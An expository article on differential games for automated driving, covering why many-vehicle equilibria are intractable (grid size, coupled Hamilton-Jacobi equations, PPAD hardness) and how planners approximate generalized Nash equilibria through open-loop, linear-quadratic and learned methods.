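# Why many-vehicle differential games are intractable, and how they are decomposed or solved for generalized Nash equilibria

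## The game that interacting vehicles play

A car on a highway on-ramp and a car in the lane that the ramp joins are heading for the same stretch of road. Both can fit if one makes a gap, but each driver would rather the other did it. Mathematicians model such situations as *differential games*, in which several players each steer a system that changes over time, and each player's best course depends on what the others do. Engineers use these games to plan the motion of automated vehicles in traffic, where the players are the human drivers and software that steer the vehicles.

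The ramp car usually arrives slower than the traffic it has to join, and the highway cars may have to brake to let it in, as *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) describes. Each cell below gives invented values for the seconds lost by the ramp car, then by the main-road car, with a collision counted as 100.

| | Main-road car keeps its speed | Main-road car brakes |
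|---|---|---|
| **Ramp car goes ahead** | 100, 100 | 0, 3 |
| **Ramp car waits** | 5, 0 | 6, 4 |

### Predicting first and planning second

Planning software for traffic usually forecasts what the other cars will do, then searches for the best path around them. According to *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025), most planners that take the behaviour of others into account still work this way. The forecast may extend each car's current speed and direction, or it may come from a trained model that outputs several possible futures with their probabilities.

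Suppose both cars in the merge use the simple forecast. The ramp car's software predicts that the main-road car will hold its speed, so the ramp car waits. The main-road car's software predicts that the ramp car will come straight into the lane, so the main-road car brakes. Both forecasts are wrong, and the result is the bottom right cell, which is worse for both cars than either outcome in which only one gives way. Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2019), in *ALGAMES*, trace the error to forecasting before planning, which makes the planner treat the other cars as obstacles whose motion it cannot affect. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, point out the opposite danger, that a car may drive unsafely if it trusts a forecast that a pedestrian will step aside.

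In dense traffic the method can fail because the search finds no path that counts as safe, and the vehicle stops or makes needless detours. Roboticists call this the *frozen robot* or *freezing robot* problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that sharper forecasts would not solve it. Even if the planner knew exactly where $n$ other agents would go, it would treat their paths as fixed and minimize its cost over its own path alone. Each additional agent would take away free space without giving any back, so in a bounded area the lowest achievable cost would rise with $n$. Uncertainty about the paths makes the problem worse because it spreads each agent's possible positions over more of the area. Better prediction therefore raises the density at which the robot freezes, but the robot will still freeze at some density.

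People get through such crowds because they make room for one another, which a fixed forecast leaves out. Trautman's argument concerns pedestrians in an open space and does not specify how many agents are needed for the problem to arise. On a road the number is probably small, since a lane offers little room to the side and a short queue of closely spaced cars can block a merge. The problem persists even with better predictors. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) still lists dense merges, unprotected left turns and narrow passages as places where predict-then-plan vehicles become too cautious or deadlock.

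### Writing the game down

A game formulation solves for all the vehicles' plans together, without relying on a fixed forecast of the others. It specifies how the vehicles move, what each one is trying to achieve, and which interactions, such as collisions, are forbidden.

For the motion, Le Cleac'h and colleagues and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues both use the *unicycle model*. Four numbers describe vehicle $i$: its two coordinates $p^x_i$ and $p^y_i$, its heading $\theta_i$ and its speed $v_i$. The player has two controls, the turning rate $\omega_i$ and the acceleration $a_i$. With a dot for the rate of change over time, the model reads

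$$\dot p^x_i = v_i\cos\theta_i,\qquad \dot p^y_i = v_i\sin\theta_i,\qquad \dot\theta_i = \omega_i,\qquad \dot v_i = a_i .$$

The vehicle moves in the direction it points, and the controls change its direction and speed. These equations are simplified and, unlike a real car, let a stationary vehicle spin on the spot. *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Hang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) keeps four state variables but replaces the turning rate with the angle of the front wheels, so the vehicle can turn only while moving.

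Stacking the four numbers of all $N$ vehicles gives the *joint state* $x$, with $4N$ entries: eight for the two-car merge, 24 for six cars. Its evolution is the *dynamics* of the game,

$$\dot x = f(t, x, u_1, \dots, u_N),$$

where $u_i = (\omega_i, a_i)$ is the control of vehicle $i$. For computation, planners cut the horizon into $T$ short time steps and write $x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_{1,k}, \dots, u_{N,k})$. In this discrete form the model goes by the name *dynamic game*. With cars the function $F$ splits into $N$ separate pieces, one per vehicle, because no driver's pedals move another car. The vehicles affect one another only through their costs and through the need to keep apart.

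The *cost* of vehicle $i$ is a single number that its player tries to make small. It adds up a running charge $g_i$ at every step and a final charge $h_i$ for where things stand at the end:

$$J_i = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} g_i(x_k, u_{i,k}) + h_i(x_T).$$

What goes into $g_i$ is a modelling choice. Le Cleac'h and colleagues charge each vehicle for its distance from a desired final state and for its use of the controls, so a vehicle's cost does not depend on the others at all. Hang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, add up safety, comfort and travel efficiency with weights that stand for different driving styles. The 2022 intersection paper has a compact version of the same idea,

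$$g_i = (1-\kappa_i)\,s_i + \kappa_i\,e_i ,$$

in which $\kappa_i$, between 0 and 1, is the vehicle's aggressiveness. The efficiency term $e_i$ grows with the square of the gap between the vehicle's speed and the maximum speed. The safety term $s_i$ contains, among other things, $1/(\Delta^2+\varepsilon)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the times at which two vehicles would reach the point where their paths meet, and $\varepsilon$ is a positive constant that keeps the fraction finite. If $\varepsilon$ is very small, arriving one second apart costs about nine times as much as arriving three seconds apart. In the merge this term makes the ramp car's cost depend on what the main-road car does, and the reverse.

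The last ingredient is a minimum distance $d$ between the positions $p_i = (p^x_i, p^y_i)$ of any two vehicles:

$$\lVert p_{i,k} - p_{j,k} \rVert \ge d \qquad \text{for every pair } i \ne j \text{ and every step } k .$$

Two cars and 40 steps give 40 such conditions, and six cars give 600, since six cars form 15 pairs. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues instead build the distance into the costs, penalizing a vehicle by the square of any shortfall below $d$. A player can then come slightly closer than $d$ to save a little time, which a hard condition would forbid.

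### Nash equilibrium

Each vehicle has its own cost, so "the best plan" has no meaning for the group until somebody says whose cost counts. The most common answer asks only for stability. Write $u_i$ for the whole plan of vehicle $i$ over the horizon and $u_{-i}$ for the plans of all the others. Together with the starting state, the plans determine every cost. A set of plans $(u_1^*,\dots,u_N^*)$ is a *Nash equilibrium* if

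$$J_i(u_i^*, u_{-i}^*) \le J_i(u_i, u_{-i}^*) \qquad \text{for every alternative plan } u_i \text{ and every vehicle } i .$$

In a Nash equilibrium, no vehicle can lower its own cost by changing only its own plan. When the minimum distance between vehicles is a hard constraint, the plans available to each vehicle depend on the others' plans, and the equilibrium is called a *generalized Nash equilibrium*.

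The table at the start has two equilibria. In one, the ramp car goes ahead and the main-road car brakes. Neither gains by changing its action alone, because the ramp car would lose six seconds by waiting and the main-road car would cause a crash by keeping its speed. In the other, the ramp car waits and the main-road car drives on. Both giving way is not an equilibrium, because either car would gain by going. The main-road car can therefore brake out of self-interest, since a crash would be worse for it.

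Both equilibria satisfy the definition, but the cars need to settle on the same one. If each plays the equilibrium it prefers, both go and they collide.

To check the inequality for the main-road car, the ramp car's software also has to know the main-road car's cost function. Le Cleac'h and colleagues assume a fairly good estimate of it. Rowold, Langmann and colleagues (2024) note in *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* that everyone on a race track wants to finish first, which makes the assumption easier to defend there than in traffic, where objectives vary widely and are often unknown. Mustafa and colleagues add that human drivers may not minimize any consistent cost. An equilibrium computed for real traffic is therefore also a forecast, and its accuracy depends on guesses about what other drivers want.

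### Fixed plans, reacting rules and replanning

The inequality leaves open what a player chooses. In an *open-loop* strategy, each player sees the starting state $x_0$ and commits to a sequence of controls, one for each step. In a *feedback* strategy, the player chooses a rule for each step that turns the current joint state into a control:

$$\text{open-loop: } u_{i,k} = \gamma_{i,k}(x_0), \qquad\qquad \text{feedback: } u_{i,k} = \gamma_{i,k}(x_k).$$

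For a single vehicle with no disturbances, the best open-loop plan and the best feedback rule produce the same trajectory. Rowold and colleagues note that with several vehicles whose interests are not exactly opposed, open-loop and feedback equilibria generally produce different trajectories, even if nothing unforeseen happens.

In the merge, suppose the ramp car considers edging towards the lane a little earlier. In the open-loop comparison, the main-road car's controls stay the same, so the ramp car changes only its own position. In the feedback comparison, the main-road car follows a rule that may make it brake in response to the ramp car's new position, which can open a gap. Unlike an open-loop equilibrium, a feedback equilibrium accounts for this influence.

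Feedback rules also handle unexpected changes in the state better, because an open-loop plan does not adjust to them. *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games* (2020) explains that a feedback equilibrium is *subgame perfect*, meaning that the remaining rules are still an equilibrium from whatever state the vehicles have reached. However, feedback rules are much larger than open-loop plans. An open-loop plan for one unicycle over 40 steps consists of 80 numbers, while a feedback rule must specify controls for every possible joint state at every step.

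Real drivers fall between the open-loop and feedback cases. A driver on the ramp may see the nearest car but miss the one behind a truck. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (Janani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats the two cases as extremes and defines games in which each player observes only some of the others, possibly different ones at different times.

In practice, most planners that compute open-loop plans make them responsive through *model predictive control* (MPC), which also goes by the name receding horizon control. The vehicle repeats a short cycle:

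1. Measure the current joint state.
2. Compute plans for all the vehicles over the next $T$ steps, starting from that state.
3. Carry out only the first step of its own plan.
4. Move the horizon forward by one step and start again from the new measurement.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues, for instance, plan three seconds ahead in 40 steps. If the ramp car's plan had the main-road car braking but that car keeps its speed, the next plan starts from its measured position and speed. Replanning differs from a feedback equilibrium because, within each cycle, the ramp car still assumes fixed sequences of controls for the others. It therefore responds to surprises but doesn't plan to provoke a response. The plan also ignores anything beyond its horizon. At 30 metres per second, three seconds cover 90 metres, so a conflict further down the road is not yet included in the calculation.

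### Competing, cooperating, or following a leader

The Nash inequality treats the merge as a competitive game in which each vehicle minimizes its own cost and all vehicles choose at the same time. The drivers need not be hostile, so the model applies to commuters who wish each other well as much as to racing drivers who block each other.

Under a cooperative reading, the vehicles minimize the sum of their costs, perhaps with weights. In the table, the sum is smallest, at 3, when the ramp car goes first, and the main-road car then loses three seconds to save the ramp car five. A driver needs a reason to accept such a loss. Robots on the same team can share their planned paths or follow common rules, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes, but strangers on a highway have made no such agreement.

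The third reading puts the players in order. In a *Stackelberg game* the leader commits to a plan first, and the follower then picks its best response. The leader knows this and plans with it. If vehicle 1 leads and $R_2(u_1)$ is the best response of vehicle 2 to the plan $u_1$, the leader solves

$$\min_{u_1} \; J_1\bigl(u_1, R_2(u_1)\bigr).$$

In the table, whichever car leads goes first and loses nothing. Le Cleac'h and colleagues describe the same effect with full trajectories, writing that the leader always has the "right of way". When each vehicle's cost depends only on its own motion, an open-loop leader can ignore the collision condition and leave the follower to satisfy it, so a slow car may cut in front of a fast one.

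The outcome of a Stackelberg game depends on which vehicle leads, and the traffic situation often doesn't determine that. Hang and colleagues made the car running the software the leader in their 2020 paper, and in their 2022 paper they chose whichever vehicle would reach the conflict point sooner. Under the 2020 rule, two cars with the same software would each take the lead, and both would go. Under the 2022 rule, they would agree on the leader if their measurements agreed. Planners that aren't described as Stackelberg games can make the same assumption. Mustafa and colleagues observe that a planner that predicts the others' reactions to each of its own candidate plans has in effect made itself the leader, and may drive too aggressively because it expects everyone else to yield. Trautman had rejected a similar model for crowds because it assumes the robot has full control over the people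 around it.

In a Nash game, the inequality is the same for every $i$ and no vehicle moves first. Le Cleac'h and colleagues draw no distinction between the car that does the computing and the cars whose motion it predicts. This equal treatment suits a merge between strangers, where neither has a settled claim to the gap. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, treats merges, unprotected turns and roundabouts as Nash games because the vehicles there respond to each other, and reserves Stackelberg games for scenes with a clearer order of commitment. Treating the vehicles equally makes the game harder to compute, because all $N$ minimizations have to hold at once and each contains the answers to the others. Beyond a few vehicles, nobody can solve them exactly.

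## Why the exact equations cannot be solved for more than a few vehicles (from 1965)

Exact methods for games between moving vehicles came from problems of pursuit. The American mathematician Rufus Isaacs began studying differential games in 1954 and collected his results in a 1965 book, *Differential Games*. In one of his examples, a fast car that turns badly tries to run down a slower pedestrian who can change direction instantly. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever the driver gains the pedestrian loses, so a single number, such as the time until capture, measures the outcome for both. The driver tries to minimize that number and the pedestrian tries to maximize it. Isaacs solved such games backwards from the end, and the equations for traffic use the same idea.

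### From one value function to one per vehicle

Take a single vehicle first. Its *value function* $V(x,t)$ is the lowest cost it can still achieve from state $x$ at time $t$. During a short interval $\Delta t$ the vehicle pays the running charge $g\,\Delta t$ and moves to the state $x+f\,\Delta t$, where the lowest remaining cost is again a value of $V$. The best control makes the sum of the two as small as possible:

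$$V(x,t)=\min_u\bigl[\,g(x,u)\,\Delta t+V(x+f(x,u)\,\Delta t,\;t+\Delta t)\bigr].$$

Expanding the right-hand side to first order, cancelling $V(x,t)$ and dividing by $\Delta t$ gives the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation*,

$$-\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}=\min_u\bigl[\,g(x,u)+\nabla V\cdot f(x,u)\bigr],\qquad V(x,T)=h(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ lists how fast the remaining cost $V$ changes with each entry of the state. At the end of the horizon, $V$ equals the terminal cost $h$, so a computer can start there and solve for $V$ backward to the present.

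For two opponents, Isaacs replaced the minimum over one control with a minimum over the pursuer's control and a maximum over the evader's. One value function still suffices, because the evader's value is the pursuer's with the sign reversed. According to *Solving nonconvex Hamilton--Jacobi--Isaacs equations with PINN-based policy iteration* (2025), the resulting *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation* has exactly one solution under standard regularity conditions if random disturbances act on every part of the motion.

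A car could use this equation in traffic by treating everyone else as a single pursuer. Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020), in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, object that the car would drive extremely conservatively, because it would always have to prepare for the worst the others could do. But drivers in a merge share an interest in avoiding a crash.

In *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (1969), Alan Starr, a graduate student at Harvard, and his professor Yu-Chi Ho removed the zero-sum condition. They had economic competition in mind as well as pursuit, and one of their examples concerns the dividend policies of rival firms. They gave each of $N$ players its own cost and therefore its own value function $V_i$. Each value function depends on the joint state. For example, the ramp car's remaining cost depends on where the main-road car is.

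For vehicles, whose controls move only themselves, the equations take a form that is easy to read. Write $x^{(j)}$ for the four entries of the joint state that belong to vehicle $j$, and $\nabla_{\!j}V_i$ for the rates at which the remaining cost of vehicle $i$ changes with those entries. A feedback Nash equilibrium then satisfies, for every $i$,

$$-\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial t}=\min_{u_i}\Bigl[\,g_i(x,u_i)+\nabla_{\!i}V_i\cdot f_i(x^{(i)},u_i)\Bigr]+\sum_{j\ne i}\nabla_{\!j}V_i\cdot f_j(x^{(j)},u_j^*),\qquad V_i(x,T)=h_i(x).$$

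The left-hand side is the rate at which the remaining cost of vehicle $i$ would fall if time passed while all the vehicles stood still. Inside the brackets, $g_i$ is the cost that vehicle $i$ incurs now, and $\nabla_{\!i}V_i\cdot f_i$ is the rate at which its future cost changes as it moves. The vehicle chooses $u_i$ to make the total as small as possible, for instance by accelerating hard now to reach a better position later. The sum adds the effect of the other vehicles' motion. Vehicle $i$ cannot choose their controls $u_j^*$, which come from their own minimizations.

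A small example shows how this ties the equations together. Suppose the running charge of each car includes the square of its acceleration $a_j$. Minimizing $a_j^2+(\partial V_j/\partial v_j)\,a_j$ gives

$$a_j^*=-\tfrac12\,\frac{\partial V_j}{\partial v_j}.$$

The ramp car's equation therefore contains a product of two unknown slopes. One is how much worse off the ramp car would be if the main-road car were faster, and the other is how much the main-road car would gain by slowing down. The main-road car's equation contains the same kind of product with the roles reversed, so neither equation can be solved before the other.

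At each joint state and instant, the $N$ minimizations form a static game, and the solver must find an equilibrium of that game before stepping further back in time. Starr and Ho point out that this is not always possible. The game may also have several equilibria, like the two in the merge table, and each one that persists gives its own set of value functions.

The value functions, which give the remaining cost, can change abruptly. If vehicles must keep a hard minimum distance, the remaining cost is infinite wherever a collision has become unavoidable, but it may be modest a few metres further back. *Physics-Informed Learning for Multiplayer Differential Games* (2026) notes that the value functions in $N$-player games generally lack continuous derivatives, so the equations may not hold in the ordinary sense at every state. Mathematicians look instead for *viscosity solutions*, which are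 generalized solutions that allow kinks.

### Counting the grid

The direct way to solve the equations is to store each $V_i$ as a table. The computer divides every state variable into grid points, fills in the final charges, and updates the tables backwards, one time step at a time, to the present.

Suppose each variable gets 50 points, which puts neighbouring points about two metres apart on a 100-metre stretch of road. A car has four state variables, so one car needs a table of $50^4$ values. Each additional car multiplies the size of every table by $50^4$ and adds another table. At 8 bytes per value, the memory needed for a single instant is as follows.

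| Vehicles | State variables | Values in one table | Memory for one table | Memory for all tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.25 million | 50 megabytes | 50 megabytes |
| 2 | 8 | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 313 terabytes | 625 terabytes |
| 3 | 12 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 zettabytes | 5.9 zettabytes |

A phone could hold the table for one car. The tables for two cars would fill a large storage system, and those for three would fill about 200 million disks of 30 terabytes each. Computing time grows in the same way. At a trillion values per second, a computer would take 39 seconds per time step to update one of the two-car tables and nearly eight years per time step to update one of the three-car tables.

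A coarser grid with ten points per variable shrinks the three-car tables to 24 terabytes in all, but it places neighbouring positions on the same road 11 metres apart, more than twice the length of a car. That spacing is too wide to determine whether a gap is large enough to merge into. Starr (1969) describes a further problem that a single decision-maker does not face. A finite table of one player's costs always has a smallest entry, but a finite table of several players' costs may contain no Nash equilibrium even when the underlying functions have one. A coarse grid can therefore lead to the false conclusion that the game has no solution.

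Symmetry removes only a few variables. On a long straight road only the distances between cars matter, which saves one coordinate in total, but every new car adds four. Starr considered acceptable results hard to get even for a single controller with more than two state variables, and called this growth the "curse of dimensionality". Huge numbers of similar cars can be easier to treat than a handful. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Autonomous Vehicles Velocity Control* (Huang, Di and colleagues, 2019) uses a mean field game, which replaces the individual cars with a density.

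These counts rule out the table as a method. Complexity theory addresses whether a better algorithm could find an equilibrium without such growth.

### Following one trajectory

Most of the table describes situations that will never arise. A planner that needs only the trajectory from the vehicles' initial joint state can use the *maximum principle* of the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin. It applies to open-loop plans, so each vehicle faces an ordinary optimization problem.

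For each vehicle, define the *Hamiltonian*

$$H_i=g_i(x,u_i)+\lambda_i\cdot f(x,u_1,\dots,u_N),$$

where the vector $\lambda_i(t)$, the *costate*, has one entry for each entry of the joint state. The costate measures how much the remaining cost of vehicle $i$ would change if something nudged the state at time $t$ while the others kept to their plans. It does the work of the gradient $\nabla V_i$, but only along one trajectory. An open-loop equilibrium without active constraints on the state must satisfy, for all $i$ at once,

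$$\dot x=f,\quad x(0)=x_0;\qquad \dot\lambda_i=-\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial x},\quad \lambda_i(T)=\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x}(x(T));\qquad u_i \text{ minimizes } H_i .$$

The state is known at the start and the condition on the costates is known at the end, so the equations form $N$ coupled *boundary-value problems*. A solver guesses a trajectory, checks how far it is from meeting the conditions at both ends, and corrects the guess.

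Starr counts $n+nN$ differential equations for a game with $n$ state variables and $N$ players. For cars, $n=4N$, which makes 24 equations for two cars and 168 for six. If the cars move independently, only the costates for a car's own four variables affect its open-loop control, so $8N$ equations are enough, or 48 for six cars. Over 40 time steps that is 1,920 numbers, whereas a table with 50 values for each of the six cars' 24 state variables would have $50^{24}$ entries.

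Like any open-loop plan, however, the result holds for only one starting state. The conditions are also only necessary, so a trajectory that satisfies them may be a poor one that small changes cannot improve. In *Learning Nash Equilibrial Hamiltonian for Two-Player Collision-Avoiding Interactions* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2025), the solver converged only after the team replaced the abrupt collision penalty with a smooth one. They also started it from several guesses to find different local equilibria, and kept the one with the best total for the two cars.

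The plan ignores reactions, too. Starr wrote down exactly what is missing. If the other vehicles follow feedback rules $\gamma_j(x,t)$, the costate equation becomes

$$\dot\lambda_i=-\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial x}-\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial u_j}\,\frac{\partial \gamma_j}{\partial x}.$$

In the merge, $\partial\gamma_j/\partial x$ is how much harder the main-road car brakes when the ramp car edges forward, and $\partial H_i/\partial u_j$ is how much that braking helps the ramp car. The sum vanishes for a single vehicle. It also vanishes in Isaacs's two-player games without binding limits on the controls, because the control that is best for the evader is also worst for the pursuer, so a small change in it has no first-order effect on either. In traffic the sum generally doesn't vanish, and to include it the solver must know the rules $\gamma_j$ at states off the trajectory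 as well as on it. The ordinary differential equations then become partial differential equations again, which must be solved on a grid.

Even the open-loop equations become slow to solve as vehicles are added. Hang and colleagues state Pontryagin's conditions for $N$ vehicles in their 2022 intersection paper, but their software applies them to two vehicles at a time. It predicts where paths will meet and starts a game between two vehicles only if the collision risk there exceeds a threshold. In a test with three vehicles, this filter cut the average computing time for the Nash solution from 22.6 to 11.6 milliseconds per step. Pairwise games can miss effects that involve three cars, such as when one car yields to a second and so blocks a third.

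### The case with an exact solution

One family of games escapes the grid without giving up feedback. In a *linear-quadratic game* the state changes in proportion to the state and the controls, and every cost is a sum of squares and products of them:

$$\dot x=Ax+\sum_{j}B_ju_j,\qquad J_i=\tfrac12\int_0^T\bigl(x^{\top}Q_ix+u_i^{\top}R_iu_i\bigr)\,dt+\tfrac12\,x(T)^{\top}S_{i,T}\,x(T).$$

The matrix $Q_i$ sets what vehicle $i$ pays for each deviation of the joint state, $R_i$ what it pays for effort, and $S_{i,T}$ its final charge. Starr and Ho guessed that the value function is itself quadratic, $V_i=\tfrac12x^{\top}S_i(t)\,x$. The best control is then a fixed matrix times the state, $u_i=-R_i^{-1}B_i^{\top}S_i\,x$. Substituting both into the Hamilton-Jacobi equation leaves a factor of $x$ on each side of every term, and what remains is an equation for the matrices alone:

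$$-\dot S_i=\bar A_i^{\top}S_i+S_i\bar A_i+Q_i-S_iB_iR_i^{-1}B_i^{\top}S_i,\qquad \bar A_i=A-\sum_{j\ne i}B_jR_j^{-1}B_j^{\top}S_j .$$

For one player this is the *Riccati equation* of control engineering. For several players, $\bar A_i$ describes how the system moves when everyone except player $i$ follows their equilibrium rule. Because $\bar A_i$ contains the other players' matrices $S_j$, the $N$ equations are coupled, and a computer integrates them together backwards from the final charges.

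A quadratic function on the joint state of three cars replaces the table's 2.4 × 10²⁰ entries with 78 coefficients. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues report that the work per time step is of order $N^3n^3$. With $n=4N$, this grows as the sixth power of the number of cars, so doubling the cars multiplies the work by 64, which is still manageable.

Starr worked through an example with two adjoining apartments, where each tenant runs a heater and loses heat through the shared wall. When the tenants are alike, both would save 7 per cent by coordinating their heating instead of following the exact equilibrium. He thought linear-quadratic games were probably the only nontrivial ones whose exact equilibria were easy to compute.

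Traffic does not fit the linear-quadratic case. The unicycle model's velocity contains the nonlinear term $v\cos\theta$. Steering and braking have limits, and Riccati solutions do not directly apply when hard limits on controls or states matter (*Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control*, 2026). Collision avoidance also fits poorly, because a quadratic cost can penalize closeness only by rewarding distance, so a car a kilometre away earns a larger reward than one at a safe 50 metres.

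Planners can still approximate the true game near a given trajectory with a linear-quadratic one, as iterative linear-quadratic solvers do repeatedly, but a close approximation of the game does not guarantee a close approximation of its equilibrium. *Stability of Feedback Solutions for Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games* studies this problem for two players by adding small nonlinear terms to the dynamics and costs of a linear-quadratic game. Earlier analyses had found that, over a finite horizon, the changed game generally has no feedback equilibrium close to the original one.

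### Two cars on a small grid

*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) applied a grid to highway driving by reducing the number of state variables. The game involved an automated car and a human-driven one on a straight two-lane road, with eight variables in the joint state. The first version kept three: the distance between the cars along the road, their difference in speed, and the automated car's position across the road. It assumed that the human stays in the left lane. A second version added the human's position across the road. The grids had $101\times17\times43$ and $75\times12\times12\times21$ points, or about 74,000 and 227,000, compared with 3.9 × 10¹³ in the full two-car table.

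On these grids a *strategic* planner solved the game five seconds ahead, in steps of half a second. The automated car was the leader at each step: it acted first, and the human responded to that action alone rather than to a whole plan. In the model, the human was more likely to choose better responses but could make mistakes. A *tactical* planner then used a detailed vehicle model to choose the steering and acceleration over the next half second. Its objective included the strategic value of the state the car would reach, so it took longer-term consequences into account.

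The tactical planner on its own did not look far enough ahead to complete either manoeuvre. When the car started behind the human in the other lane, it overtook but never merged in front. When it started behind in the same lane, it accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. With the strategic value added, the car completed both manoeuvres, reaching almost 40 metres per second in the same-lane case, about 5 above its target speed. With the richer grid, the car first drove up close behind the human to encourage a lane change and went around only if the human stayed in the lane.

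Fisac and colleagues then checked whether the longer horizon alone explained the gain. They extended the tactical planner's horizon to two seconds and started it from several trajectories, which made it too slow for real-time use. It still failed to overtake. When the human held a steady 24 metres per second, the planner kept predicting that she would speed up, and it had to brake hard. It failed because it assumed the human knew the car's plan seconds in advance, an assumption the feedback game does not make. The tests covered only a few simulated manoeuvres, with a trajectory optimizer in place of a human driver.

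They restricted the method to pairs of vehicles because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. A third car would add a relative position, a lateral position and a relative speed to their grid, which at the same resolution would multiply the number of points by $75\times12\times21=18{,}900$, to 4.3 billion. The algorithm also tries every combination of actions at every point, so if each car had 25 actions to choose from, the total work would grow by a factor of about 470,000. A calculation that took one second for two cars would then take about five and a half days for three. It would also have to be repeated, because the planner needs tables prepared in advance for each kind of road situation it may meet.

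### Learned value functions

Neural networks have since produced approximate solutions to games too large for a grid, mostly with two players. A network can represent a value function without storing a value for every grid point, and its training uses a sample of states instead of all of them.

Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Value Approximation for General-sum Differential Games with State Constraints*, put the practical limit of conventional numerical methods at about six dimensions. They trained networks for two unicycle cars, which makes nine dimensions including time, and for two drones, which makes thirteen, the largest such problem they knew of. For each game, they solved Pontryagin's conditions from 1,000 starting states, then trained the network to match the values and gradients along the resulting trajectories, while penalizing violations of the Hamilton-Jacobi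 equations at other sampled states. Generating the data and training took 24 to 33 hours per game.

The trained network gives a control for any state without a new optimization. Zhang and colleagues tested it from 600 starting states per game, all of them states from which the boundary-value solver had found collision-free trajectories. It collided less often than a network trained only on trajectories, but it still had some collisions. The training data also come from open-loop solutions. Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier experiments in which open-loop and feedback values agreed, but Starr's extra term gives a reason to expect them to differ in other games. The drone game has only two players, although it has as many state variables as a game between three cars.

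*From open-loop representations to closed-loop feedback implementations in differential games* (2026) also trains networks on open-loop solutions, for a two-player surveillance game that descends from Isaacs's pursuit problems. In that game, a player who updates the control only at intervals can lose to the opponent near a *dispersal surface*, a set of states from which two courses of action are equally good. A merge in which either car could go first is similar.

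*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports a much larger number, more than 16,000 inputs, for a small racing car that avoids collisions in real time. But those inputs are observations from the car's own viewpoint. The problem is also a game against a worst-case disturbance, so it requires one value function and no equilibrium between drivers with different goals.

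*Physics-Informed Learning for Multiplayer Differential Games* does address all $N$ coupled equations. Training always leaves some error in the value functions, so the paper aims for an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can change its own strategy to lower its cost by more than a small amount ε.

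## What complexity theory proves about finding equilibria (2006 to 2026)

Coarser grids and neural networks reduce the memory needed to store value functions. Even with unlimited memory, the solver would have to find an equilibrium of the static game that the vehicles play at each joint state. This is hard for some static games, even when the full description fits on one page.

### Equilibria that involve chance

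In the merge table, a computer can check each of the four cells to see whether either car would gain by switching. Two players with $n$ actions each have $n^2$ cells, so this check stays quick as $n$ grows, but it may find no cell where both cars would stay put. For example, a racing car may want to block the car behind by being on the same side of the track, while the car behind wants the free side. Whichever sides they pick, one of them would gain by switching. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may use *mixed strategies*, choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. In the racing example, each car chooses its side by tossing a coin.

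Besides the two equilibria in which one car clearly goes first, the merge has a mixed equilibrium. If the main-road car keeps its speed with probability $q$, the ramp car expects to lose $100q$ seconds by going and $5q+6(1-q)$ by waiting. These are equal at $q=6/101$. The same calculation for the main-road car shows that the ramp car goes with probability $4/101$. At these probabilities, each car is indifferent between its two actions and gives way at least 94% of the time.

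Those probabilities were easy to find because both cars use both of their actions. In any two-player game, linear equations and inequalities determine the probabilities once the actions each player uses are known. But with 20 actions each, there are about a trillion combinations of used actions, even though the game's costs are only 800 numbers. Some methods are better than trying every combination, but no known method takes *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time on every game stays below some fixed power of the size of the table.

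### The end of the line

Computer scientists often show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete, but NP is a class of yes-or-no questions. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that this approach fails for Nash equilibria because the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes. In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for search problems like finding an equilibrium, where a solution always exists.

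PPAD contains the search problems that a computer can translate in polynomial time into one called *End of the Line*. The input to that problem is two circuits, $S$ and $P$, which propose a successor and a predecessor for each string of $n$ bits. An arrow runs from $x$ to $y$ if $S(x)=y$ and $P(y)=x$. Each string then has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. The all-zero string has an arrow out and none in, so it starts a line. Since there are only $2^n$ strings, that line must end, and the task is to find its end or either end of another line.

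Following the arrows always works, but with 100-bit strings the line can have about $10^{30}$ steps, even if the circuits are small. At a trillion steps per second, that would take about 40 billion years. According to *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023), certain cryptographic assumptions imply that no polynomial-time method can solve every problem in PPAD. Nobody has proved this without assumptions.

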